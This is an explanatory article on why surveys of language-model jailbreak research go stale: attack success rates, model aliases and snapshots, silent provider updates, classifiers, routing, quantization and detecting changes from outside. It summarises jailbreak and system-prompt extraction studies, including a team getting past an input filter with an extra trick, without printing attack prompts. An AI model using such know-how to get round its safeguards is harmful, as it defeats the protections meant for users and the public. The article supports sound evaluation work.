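# Why surveys of language model jailbreaks and robustness go out of date quickly

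## What a jailbreak survey reports and how it becomes outdated

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. Users began posting jailbreaks on blogs and social media shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers have since collected them, sorted them into types and written programs that produce them automatically. There are now hundreds of papers on the subject. Surveys introduce newcomers to this research, but many of the surveys' statements stop being true within months.

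Jailbreak research grew out of older work on adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make a machine learning model fail. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of an image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign after a small change to the picture. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as its developers intended when people choose inputs to break it. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, distinguish adversarial attacks from jailbreaks by the attacker's aim. An adversarial attack usually aims to cause an error, such as a wrong label, while a jailbreak aims to produce an output that breaks the safety rules. That output can be harmful because it is fluent and correct.

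A survey differs from the papers it covers. In an attack paper, researchers describe a new way of getting past a model's refusals and report how often it worked on some models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test requests with a fixed scoring rule, so that different teams can compare attacks, defenses or models; HarmBench, for example, covers 18 attacks and 32 models. Survey authors read the attack papers, defense papers and benchmarks, arrange them in categories and draw general conclusions, usually without experiments of their own. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compare their work with twelve surveys, and the comparison lists no tested models, attacks or defenses for any of the twelve. The success rates in a survey are therefore mostly second-hand. They come from experiments that other teams ran at various times and under various conditions. (SoK stands for "systematization of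 knowledge", a genre of security paper that can combine review and experiment. Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 studies, last updating the collection in May 2026, and also ran their own tests.)

### The usual parts of a survey

The 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues is organized much like later surveys. It introduces language models and safety training, then covers attacks on text-only models, on models that also accept images, and on larger systems that contain a language model, followed by causes and defenses. It also classifies attacks by whether the attacker can read the model's internal parameters (white-box) or can only send inputs and see the outputs (black-box). Success rates appear alongside the descriptions of the attacks.

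*From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends this structure to agents, which are language models with tools, memory and some ability to plan. It sorts attacks by whether they act during training or use and by how much access the attacker has to the model. It also lists the datasets of test requests and divides the ways of scoring an attack into five kinds: human evaluation, Google's Perspective API for toxic language, scoring by another language model, keyword matching, and custom methods. It sorts defenses by whether they check the input, the output or both. It ends with open problems, including the need for more varied datasets and the security of systems with several agents.

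*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) organizes the field by attack, defense and evaluation, and includes a table showing what nine earlier surveys cover. Such comparisons are common because survey authors justify a new survey by the gaps in old ones. Lin and colleagues found earlier surveys too narrow for a fast-growing field, and Mao and colleagues warned that existing reviews may lack the newest techniques and so be outdated. Later researchers can make the same criticisms of these surveys.

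### Attack success rate and what it depends on

The central number in this literature is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a response that the judge counts as a success. The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. In symbols:

ASR = (1 / |S|) × Σ Y(s), summed over all requests s in S

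Here S is the set of test requests, |S| is their number, and Y(s) is 1 if the judge counts the response to s as a success and 0 otherwise. With 27 successes in 100 requests, the ASR is 27%.

Hong and colleagues treat every such rate as a property of the whole configuration, so they consider two results directly comparable only when the model, attack, defense, set of requests, judge and detailed settings all match. It helps readers of surveys to count the attempt budget and the date separately. An ASR then depends on seven things: the attack, the model version, the safeguards, the test requests, the attempt budget, the judge and the date.

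An attack's name doesn't fully specify what the researchers ran. Some attacks use a second language model, an assistant, to write the prompts. When Hong and colleagues changed only the assistant in one such attack, its attack success rate against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 27% to 61%. A survey entry that listed only the names of the attack and the target would be the same in both cases.

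Differences between model versions can be larger still. Across the same 16 black-box attacks, without added defenses, the average ASR was 4.7% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 38.9% on its older GPT-4.1, though one attack succeeded on GPT-5.2 for 41.8% of requests. A low rate does not always mean that a model is safe. Ministral-8B, another small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when the researchers asked directly, but to only 24.8% on average when an attack had rewritten them. In some of these cases, the model failed to understand the rewritten request. Similarly, Shayegani and colleagues report that GPT-4 could read an encoded request that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not, which opened it to an attack that failed on the older model. An old success rate can therefore be either too high or too low for a newer model.

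The choice of test requests also affects the results. Hong and colleagues chose 50 requests that models often answered without any attack and 50 that they rarely answered. Testing the same models on only one of these sets would have given different results.

The attempt budget is the number of tries or queries that an attack may use for each request. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% for one try, about 40% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The formula is only a rough guide because real tries are not independent. Some requests fail on every try, and some attacks use each refusal to improve the next prompt. Budgets do vary this much. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the white-box optimization attacks averaged about 59 logged calls per request, while the simplest method used one.

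Lin and colleagues note that some researchers judge whether an attack succeeded by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry" in the response, while others ask a language model. A phrase check can miss a harmful answer that begins with a disclaimer, and it can count a harmless answer as a success because it contains no refusal. Changing only the judge's setup can move the attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

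The date of a test matters most for models hosted on a provider's servers, because the provider can change the model between two runs. Hong and colleagues therefore call results from hosted models "timestamp-anchored measurements". A researcher who has downloaded a model can fix the version, settings and random seed, and get the same outputs again on the same hardware and software.

### What stands behind a model name

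A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider offers under a fixed identifier. An alias is a general model name, such as GPT-4, that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. A table entry that gives only an alias does not show which version the researchers tested.

Even the exact model version would not describe the whole system. Safety training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Safeguards are protections around the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's text), classifiers that screen inputs or outputs, routing that sends a request to one model or another, and account enforcement (limits or suspensions for users who break the provider's rules). Changing any of these safeguards can change an ASR even if the weights stay the same.

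In one early result, a safeguard largely determined an attack's measured success rate. Shayegani and colleagues report that an automated attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded only about 2.1% of the time on the chat interface of Anthropic's Claude, far less than on other chatbots. Zou and colleagues attributed the low rate to an input filter, which they got past with an additional trick.

Because of routing, the model that answers a request may not be the one listed in the table. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that requests to Claude Fable 5 could go to another model, Opus 4.8, if they triggered safeguards. A team that sent harmful requests to Fable 5 might therefore have scored answers from Opus 4.8. Account enforcement can also limit the number of attempts. An attack that needs a hundred tries will do badly if the provider suspends the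 account after twenty.

### One table entry and what it leaves out

In their survey, Shayegani and colleagues report an attack success rate of 68.9% for GPT-4 and 70.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both figures come from a study by Shen and colleagues, who gathered 6,387 prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sources and identified 666 of them as jailbreaks. The survey describes this collection in some detail but omits much of what a reader would need to reproduce the GPT-4 figure or compare it with others.

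| Factor | What the survey gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Jailbreak prompts that users had shared online | How the prompts combine into one figure |
| Model version | "GPT-4" | The snapshot |
| Safeguards | Separate results for three external filters | The system prompt and the provider's own filters during the test |
| Test requests | 30 questions, written by GPT-4, for each of 13 banned scenarios | The wording of the questions |
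| Attempt budget | Nothing | The number of tries per question |
| Judge | Nothing | The rule, model or person that scored the answers |
| Date | The period of prompt collection, December 2022 to May 2023 | The days on which the team queried the model |

These gaps affect how the figure compares with others in the survey. At 68.9%, against 70.8% for its predecessor, GPT-4 looks hardly safer. Yet the same survey reports that Liu and colleagues, using 78 jailbreak prompts and 40 handwritten questions, found GPT-4 significantly more robust. It also reports that combined attacks by Wei and colleagues had a 100% attack success rate on both models. These results can all be correct because the attacks and questions differed, so the survey cannot provide a single number for GPT-4's resistance to jailbreaks.

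Evaluations of language models generally often omit details, and a survey author cannot report what the original paper left out. In Iacono's audit of 40 studies from 2025 and 2026, seven precisely identified the model version tested. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so this count cannot be used to estimate the rate across the whole field. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a much larger audit of papers that apply language models in various domains, reports that 18.4% of full-text papers explicitly gave an evaluation date.

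### Wrong results and outdated results

A result is wrong if the evidence never supported it, for instance because the judge counted harmless answers as successes, and outdated if it correctly described a system that has since changed or gone out of use. The survey by Chen and colleagues contains an example of each. Its introduction attributes Meta's Llama models to Google, which was already wrong when the survey was published. It also describes GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna as "mainstream" models, which was reasonable in 2023, but by January 2026 OpenAI had moved on to the GPT-5 series.

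According to Iacono, a dated result remains evidence about the system tested, but the conclusion may apply to fewer systems over time. Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion is still supported after systems change. Much depends on how the result is worded. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true, while "large language models achieve 68%" becomes doubtful as new models appear.

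Shayegani and colleagues describe a system that changed while researchers were still studying it. Direct requests for private information once worked on ChatGPT but then stopped working. By March 2023, existing jailbreak prompts also failed to extract it, and Shayegani and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had patched the system by hand. They write that Microsoft's Bing, "as of the writing", still gave out people's email addresses on direct request. From that phrase a reader can learn when the claim was true, but not whether it is still true.

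In principle, researchers can distinguish an error from an outdated result by rerunning the test on the original snapshot with the original safeguards and settings. If they get roughly the old rate, the result was sound but is now outdated. But nobody can do this once the provider has withdrawn the snapshot, or if the paper recorded only an alias. A later team that gets a different number may then be unable to tell whether the first team made a mistake.

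### Three kinds of update

Researchers who interviewed survey authors about their updating practices distinguish empirical, structural and interpretive updates. An empirical update changes numbers and examples, for instance by adding a newer model's attack success rate next to GPT-4's 68.9%. The new figure would need the same seven details as the old one.

A structural update changes a survey's categories. Most early schemes are based on the assumption that a successful jailbreak produces harmful text. Mao and colleagues illustrate an attack on a shopping agent in which the user asks for 20 apples and the attacker gets the agent to add 10 bananas to the cart. The output need not look harmful, so a survey's author has to widen the definition of success before classifying this attack.

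An interpretive update changes a survey's conclusion, and new results can make one necessary. In 2023 Shayegani and colleagues judged that external filters did little against jailbreaks, because three of them had lowered the average attack success rate by only 3.2%, 5.8% and 1.9%. Hong and colleagues later tested a crude output filter on six hosted models. The average attack success rate fell from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions dropped by 60.6 percentage points. The later result does not refute the earlier one, because the filters and tests differed. But a survey can no longer conclude that filters in general barely work, since some work but make models much less useful to ordinary users. Its author would need to revise the old conclusion as well as add the new figures.

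## Closed models that change without notice

A closed model runs only on its provider's servers. Other people can send it requests through a chat website or an API (an interface for programs), but they cannot copy it or look inside. The provider can adjust or replace it at any time without changing its name. A silent update is a change to a deployed system that the provider does not announce or does not tie to a new identifier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper for companies that build products on such models, describes providers changing the weights, the safety policies and the serving infrastructure (the machines and software that run the model) behind an unchanged API address. Any of these changes can change an attack's success rate, so a survey can go out of date even if nobody publishes a new attack.

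### How a provider changes a system under the same name

The simplest method is to point an alias, the model's general name, at a newer snapshot. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded one such switch in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (also known as *JailbreakRadar*). On February 16, 2024, OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 alias from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 snapshot. Two teams that tested "GPT-3.5" a week apart could therefore have tested different models. The alias apparently skipped a snapshot that OpenAI had released in November 2023, so an alias does not always point to the newest version.

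*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a deployed model can change and notes that providers often give no notice. These include further training of the weights, through fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of examples) or reinforcement learning, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits and makes the model cheaper to run. A provider that fine-tunes a model for safety intends it to refuse more, but quantizing a model can also affect refusals, even if the provider only wants to save money.

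The system prompt is easier to change because it is only text. In 2025, modified system prompts caused three incidents with Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. Chauvin and colleagues attribute these incidents to rogue employees or bad updates. Some system prompts change without anyone editing them. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) studied open models whose chat template, the code that formats a request for the model, writes the current date above the user's message. Their input therefore changes slightly every day.

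Classifiers sit outside the model, so a provider can add or adjust one while the snapshot keeps its name. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work at a hypothetical AI company. One classifier checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the request and the answer together. The company pays people who report jailbreaks and buys others on black markets. It adds these jailbreaks and any that the output classifier catches to the training data for the model and the classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours.

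If a provider patches its system daily, a study that takes weeks will test many versions of it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in language model systems, reports testing from August 20 to September 10, 2025. The company in the example would have updated its system about twenty times in that period. The tests could also cause some of the changes. If the output classifier catches a jailbreak on Monday, the company may have trained the model on it by Tuesday, and a researcher who repeats the test then will get a lower success rate. Clymer and colleagues invented this company, so its 24-hour cycle illustrates what a provider could do and doesn't document any real provider's practice.

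Routing can send some requests to a different model. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and someone who sends only harmless requests may never notice. Routing can also go wrong. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

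### Old jailbreak prompts on newer snapshots of GPT-3.5

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured how well jailbreak prompts worked as OpenAI updated GPT-3.5. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online and grouped similar ones together. For the main test they used 55 prompts from the eleven largest groups. They also drew a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups. They combined the prompts with questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and counted a success when the response answered the question instead of refusing it or only describing the subject. They ran this test on three dated snapshots of the model from 2023.

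| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Questions asked directly | 55 main prompts, average | 55 main prompts, best | 129 other prompts, average | 129 other prompts, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Little changed between March and June. On the November snapshot, the main jailbreak prompts almost stopped working, but the model still answered about 41% of direct questions, so it had evidently not become more cautious about the questions themselves. It answered direct questions four times as often as the same kind of question inside a jailbreak prompt.

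Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. The November snapshot still refused to answer, so the wording around the question seems to have triggered the refusals. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. They could not confirm this from outside. Either a separate classifier or extra training on known jailbreak prompts could have produced the same refusals.

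Whatever OpenAI had changed worked less well against unfamiliar wording. When the researchers reworded the 55 prompts automatically, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. They needed an average of about seven to ten rewordings per prompt to exceed the earlier rate, so the extra attempts may explain part of the rise.

Shen and colleagues also report that 37 of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on the March snapshot, while 39 of the 55 (70.9%) succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November snapshot. Three of the less popular prompts, from the sample of 129, still had success rates above 80% in November. A survey author who saw only the averages could easily have concluded that OpenAI had dealt with old jailbreak prompts.

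### A survey's figures before and after the update

Shayegani and colleagues published their survey in October 2023, weeks before the November snapshot. The jailbreak success rates they reported, 70.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 68.9% for GPT-4, came from an earlier version of the paper by Shen and colleagues, which had about half as many jailbreak prompts. The later version also contains a figure of 70.9%, but that is the share of jailbreak prompts that had nearly stopped working.

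In December 2023, the survey's figure for GPT-3.5 was roughly right for some people who used "GPT-3.5" and far too high for others. On the March and June snapshots, the prompts in the later paper would probably have succeeded about two-thirds of the time, close to the survey's figure. The same rate applied to the alias, which by Chu and colleagues' account still pointed to the June snapshot. On the November snapshot, the rate was about 10%. The survey's figure stopped describing the alias in February 2024, when the alias moved to the January snapshot. Chu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts written by people mostly failed on that snapshot.

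There is less evidence for GPT-4, because Shen and colleagues did not publish the same test on later GPT-4 snapshots. Chu and colleagues tested three popular sets of human-written prompts on the June 2023 snapshot and found success rates of 62%, 51% and 8%. They used different questions and a different judge, so these rates neither confirm nor refute the survey's 68.9%. The range of rates does suggest that human-written jailbreaks differ widely in success, which a single average doesn't show.

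In the later version of their paper, Shen and colleagues name the March 2023 snapshots of both models and say they chose fixed versions so that others could reproduce the results. If the survey had included these snapshot identifiers, the December reader could have seen that OpenAI had released newer versions of GPT-3.5 since the one behind the survey's figure.

### Tests every two weeks

Chu and colleagues took more frequent snapshots, repeating the black-box attacks from their main study on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks and calling both models by their aliases. The main study covered 17 attacks on eight models with 160 forbidden questions, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The judge agreed with the human majority on 94.84% of the 640 responses that people had also labeled.

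The largest change came on February 16, when the GPT-3.5 alias moved to the new snapshot. All but one of the attacks became less successful. Human-written prompts and most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it lost much of their effect, while three automated methods that generate new prompts remained comparatively effective. This fits Shen and colleagues' findings, since a safeguard that recognizes familiar wording is less useful against an attack that keeps generating new prompts. The GPT-4 alias stayed on its June 2023 snapshot throughout, and the researchers saw only minor declines in two attacks on it.

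They also saw small fluctuations in GPT-3.5 after the switch, while the snapshot's name stayed the same, and suspected that OpenAI was still making minor updates. Chance could also explain small changes. If a model's answers to n requests are independent, the standard deviation of the measured success rate is at most √(0.25/n), or about 4 percentage points for 160 questions. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of up to 5.6 points, so two tests of an unchanged system could differ by as much as 11 points without this being unusual. Chu and colleagues asked for the most likely response each time, which should reduce the variation but doesn't remove it. Chauvin and colleagues found inputs to which most of the hosted models they tested gave varying answers even at the least random setting.

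The date in the system prompt can make a patch even harder to recognize. Zahran and colleagues ran their own copies of six open models, with weights, prompts and settings fixed, so no provider could have interfered. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of benchmark answers between right and wrong, about as many as changing the batch size, the number of requests processed together. On the small model Llama-3.2-3B, switching to another plausible date made 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail. A researcher who saw such a drop on a closed model would probably assume the provider had patched it.

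Such retests are also biased. Zahran and colleagues started from jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so they could find jailbreaks that had stopped working but not prompts that had started working. The same applies to many collections of jailbreaks, because people tend to save prompts that worked. Some of those prompts worked partly by luck and will fail on another try. To separate this effect from a real update, a researcher has to repeat each prompt several times on both dates and include prompts that failed the first time.

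### Updates that make a model easier to attack

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, found a newer snapshot that was weaker than the older one, whereas the GPT-3.5 results might suggest that providers' updates gradually close holes. The researchers gave each model a secret key in its system prompt, told it to keep the key confidential, and then tried to extract it with 16 kinds of attack, in about 1,000 attempts per snapshot. An attack succeeded if the key appeared in the response. The success rates measure how often a secret leaked, so they are not comparable with rates for harmful questions.

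GPT-3.5 Turbo changed most clearly between snapshots, and for the worse. Its November 2023 snapshot leaked the key in 4.63% of attempts and its January 2024 snapshot in 16.11%, a difference very unlikely to be chance with so many attempts. Among the other differences, only the drop from 1.01% to 0.10% between the first two GPT-4o snapshots is large enough to suggest a real change. The last two GPT-4o snapshots had rates of 0.10% and 0.20%, or one leak against two, and three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo had rates of 1.81%, 2.13% and 2.31%.

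The January 2024 snapshot is also the one that most attacks had trouble with in the tests by Chu and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Chu and colleagues compared it with the June 2023 snapshot and asked harmful questions, while Evertz and colleagues compared it with the November 2023 snapshot and tried to extract a secret. An update can make a model better at one kind of refusal and worse at another, so a survey author who has seen only one of these tests cannot say whether robustness has improved or declined.

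Many research teams use a hosted model to judge responses, and a silent update to that judge can also change the measured success rate, even if the target model stays the same. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study of hate speech detection that had described its model only as "GPT-4". Using the same method and posts, the June 2023 snapshot detected 82.05% of the hateful posts in one dataset, while a January 2024 preview version detected 41.03%. They did not test a jailbreak judge, but if one changed this much, a reader might see the attack success rate halve and credit the target model with an improvement.

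In most papers, a reader cannot check which model version the researchers used. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 in which language models were central to security research, with two reviewers assessing each paper. Of these, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the model precisely, for example by omitting the snapshot or quantization level. Another nine had the problem in part. None of these papers discussed it. The review covers eight leading security and software engineering conferences and includes papers that use language models as tools, so the share among jailbreak papers alone may differ.

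### Which results other researchers can repeat

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that unreported updates to closed models make reproducing results "nearly impossible". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also lists closed models, changing safety policies and randomness in text generation as obstacles. Rando and colleagues give no measurements to support their claim, and the tests on dated snapshots suggest that they overstate the problem for some results.

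While a provider still offers a snapshot, other teams can rerun the old prompts on it. Evertz and colleagues tested GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot about two years after its release. Such a test is a reasonable check on the original result, although the provider may have since changed the safeguards around the model.

Researchers can no longer test a snapshot once its provider retires it. Evertz and colleagues write that they tested all available snapshots, but their list for GPT-3.5 Turbo begins with November 2023. OpenAI had presumably retired the March and June versions, on which Shen and colleagues had measured success rates of 68.5% and 67.1%. If Shen and colleagues have kept the responses, someone can score them again with a better judge, but nobody can allow the attacks more attempts, ask different questions or try a new attack on those versions. To show that its attack beats an older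 one, a team has to run both on a newer model or rely on the older attack's published rate.

Open weights last longer, because a provider cannot change or withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The model's name is still not enough to repeat a test. Evertz and colleagues ran their secret-key attacks on open models at several levels of quantization, using copies from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. These are some of the success rates:

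| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantized models appear more vulnerable. This holds for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but the 2-bit copy of Llama 2 from Ollama leaked the key less often than the full model. Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama from different sources leaked the key in 15.5% and 58.2% of attempts. A survey entry for "CodeLlama 7B" could therefore be badly wrong for a reader who runs a different copy, even if nobody has updated the model.

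An exact rerun has to match even the date in the system prompt. When Zahran and colleagues fixed the date along with the rest of the setup, their reruns matched the earlier outputs byte for byte. None of the eleven evaluation programs and leaderboards they examined fixes the date by default, and none of 16 published papers that used models whose templates insert the date stated it.

A result that can be repeated exactly on a downloaded model is still weak evidence about a closed one, because the downloaded model has different safety training and none of the provider's classifiers, routing or account rules. Evertz and colleagues judged that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed had at least probably extended findings from some models to others without sufficient tests. If a survey replaces a GPT-3.5 result that can't be repeated with a Llama result that can, the new number is more reliable but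 applies to a different system.

The claim by Rando and colleagues is therefore too strong for attacks on open weights and on dated snapshots that a provider still offers. It fits results that researchers reported under a model alias or obtained on a snapshot that is no longer available. Few papers identify the model precisely, so such results may be a large part of what surveys cite.

### Detecting a change from outside

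Since providers do not always announce updates, researchers have tried to detect them from a model's answers. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) collect two samples of text from an API at different times and use a statistical test to check whether simple linguistic and psychological features of the wording have the same distribution in both. They could tell apart five OpenAI models and Llama 3 70B. The method takes less computation than rerunning a benchmark, but two versions of one model with slightly different safety policies are harder to tell apart than different models.

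Another approach compares an API with a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) concerns companies that host open-weight models and might secretly substitute a cheaper version, such as a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2. An auditor can run the authentic model and test whether the API's responses could have come from it. The queries need to look ordinary, because a dishonest company could recognize unusual ones and send only those to the real model. Outsiders can't use this method on closed models such as GPT-4 because they have no authentic copy.

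Chauvin and colleagues need only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each response. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the highest one. For two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ at temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is:

p₁ / p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂) / T)

If the top scores are equal, the model picks each of those tokens equally often. If an update then raises one score by only 0.01, the ratio of the tokens' probabilities at a temperature of 0.001 becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model picks that token practically every time. An input with tied top scores, which Chauvin and colleagues call a border input, is therefore extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights.

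They find border inputs by sending each of a set of random texts to the model three times at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial APIs they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later they send the same inputs again and compare the distribution of answers. They tried the method on 131 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a model), covering 78 models and 34 providers, and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

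However, a detected change is not necessarily a safety update. Fine-tuning, quantization or new hardware may trigger the test, and the researcher can't tell from the result which of these happened or whether the model became easier to jailbreak. The test can also miss safety updates. A classifier that blocks only requests about weapons would not affect the answers to random text, so the researcher would see no change even though attacks involving weapons requests might now succeed far less often.

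To find changes that matter for jailbreaks, researchers have to send harmful requests as well and compare the outcomes one by one. *RADE* (2026), a paper on the safe deployment of language model systems, suggests a simple measure:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the kinds of outcome that the old and new versions give for request x, such as answering or refusing, and D is the probability that they differ. Testers estimate D as the share of a fixed set of requests for which the outcomes differ. Suppose that the old version answers 30 out of 100 harmful requests and the new version answers 30 others. The attack success rate is 30% both times, so a survey that tracked only that rate would report no change, but D is 60%. D does not count cases where both versions answer a request but the new answer is more dangerous, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content of the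 answers too.

All of these comparisons require a sample from before the change. A team that starts monitoring an API today can date future updates, but it cannot determine which version of GPT-4 answered a 2023 test that didn't record the version, unless someone kept the responses.

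## New papers and new models during the writing of a survey

A survey would fall behind even if providers announced every change to their models. Its authors have to stop looking for papers at some point, called the search cut-off date, and after that researchers publish attacks and companies release models that the survey doesn't cover. Some people will read the survey a year or more later.

### From the search cut-off to the reader

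After the cut-off, survey authors screen the papers they have found by title and abstract, discard those on other subjects, and read the rest closely enough to record each attack, target model and success rate. A paper that appears during these weeks will be missing from the survey unless the authors repeat the search.

Some of the papers that survey authors have already read also change while they write. Many researchers post a preprint, a version that has not yet been peer reviewed, and later replace it with a revised one. For example, Shen and colleagues revised their preprint after Shayegani and colleagues had cited it. Survey authors therefore have to recheck old papers as well as look for new ones.

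The authors then submit the survey to a journal or conference for peer review. *Frontier Lag* uses 180 days as the approximate median time from submission to publication in the fields it covers, such as medicine, law and education. A jailbreak survey may take more or less time.

Authors can add recent work during review. Iacono found that several journal articles had added newer models during revision. In a survey, such additions can blur the cut-off date. If authors add one attack paper from May because a reviewer asked for it, readers will probably assume that the survey covers everything up to May, even though it may lack twenty others from that month. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by stating when they last updated their collection of studies.

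### How many papers appear

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives two very different figures for the size of the literature. According to the larger, which comes from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, researchers published over 250,000 papers about language models in the two years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Nearly 50,000 of those were on safety, an average of about 2,000 a month.

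Most of these papers have little to do with jailbreaks, and many may have little to do with safety. Keyword searches also return papers that mention a subject only in passing. When the researchers searched for papers on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as facts, they got about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned hallucination only as background in the abstract. Searches for "jailbreak" also return papers about removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone.

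The smaller figure in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, 258, is the number of jailbreak papers the researchers checked by hand, excluding surveys. Twelve of these papers present benchmarks. The 258 papers date from November 30, 2022 to November 1, 2024, an average of about 11 a month. Keyword searches for the other 246 papers returned too many results, most of them irrelevant, so the researchers instead went through four lists of safety papers that other people maintain on GitHub.

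The count of 258 papers is therefore a minimum, since it excludes any that the lists' maintainers overlooked or didn't think worth adding. A survey author who wants to cover the whole field has to search more widely and then discard far more results.

Both counts stop in November 2024, and the monthly numbers have probably risen since. A post by the library of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology quotes a statement by arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. ArXiv says submissions have increased greatly in all its categories, most noticeably in computer science, partly because language models make papers fast and easy to write.

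### What slows screening

*Frontier Lag* shows that a keyword search can return many irrelevant papers and still miss relevant ones. The researchers searched a large database of papers for terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude" and got 112,303 results. Only 18,574 of these, about 17%, tested a named language model on a practical task and met the other criteria. The researchers then checked a random sample of papers on related topics that the search had not returned, and estimated that it had found only about 60% of the papers that qualified. It would have missed, for example, a medical paper with "conversational assistant" in its title and GPT-4 named only in its methods section.

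Jailbreak researchers have not settled on a vocabulary, which makes such searches harder. One team may call an input a jailbreak, while another calls a similar input an adversarial prompt or presents it as part of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Some write about prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to someone else's request to mislead the model. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* treats prompt injection as a separate topic. A search for "jailbreak" alone misses papers that use only the other terms, but adding those terms brings in many papers unrelated to getting past a model's refusals.

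Near-duplicate attacks also take time to screen, because two papers can give different names to almost the same method and their abstracts may not reveal this. The person screening has to compare the methods in detail, and possibly the code. If the survey lists ten variants of one method as ten attacks, readers will overestimate how many kinds of attack researchers have tested. But discarding every variant would also be a mistake, since Hong and colleagues found that a change as small as using a different assistant model can greatly alter an attack's success rate.

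Survey authors could use a language model to shorten the first stage of screening. *Frontier Lag* used a DeepSeek model to decide from the title and abstract whether each search result qualified, and checked this kind of sorting against a much smaller set of papers that two people had coded. The method would help less with near-duplicates, which are often impossible to recognize from an abstract, and it would not speed up peer review.

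### New models in a one-year example

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from over 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

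These figures give a rough estimate of how many times the lead changes before someone reads a survey:

N ≈ T / m

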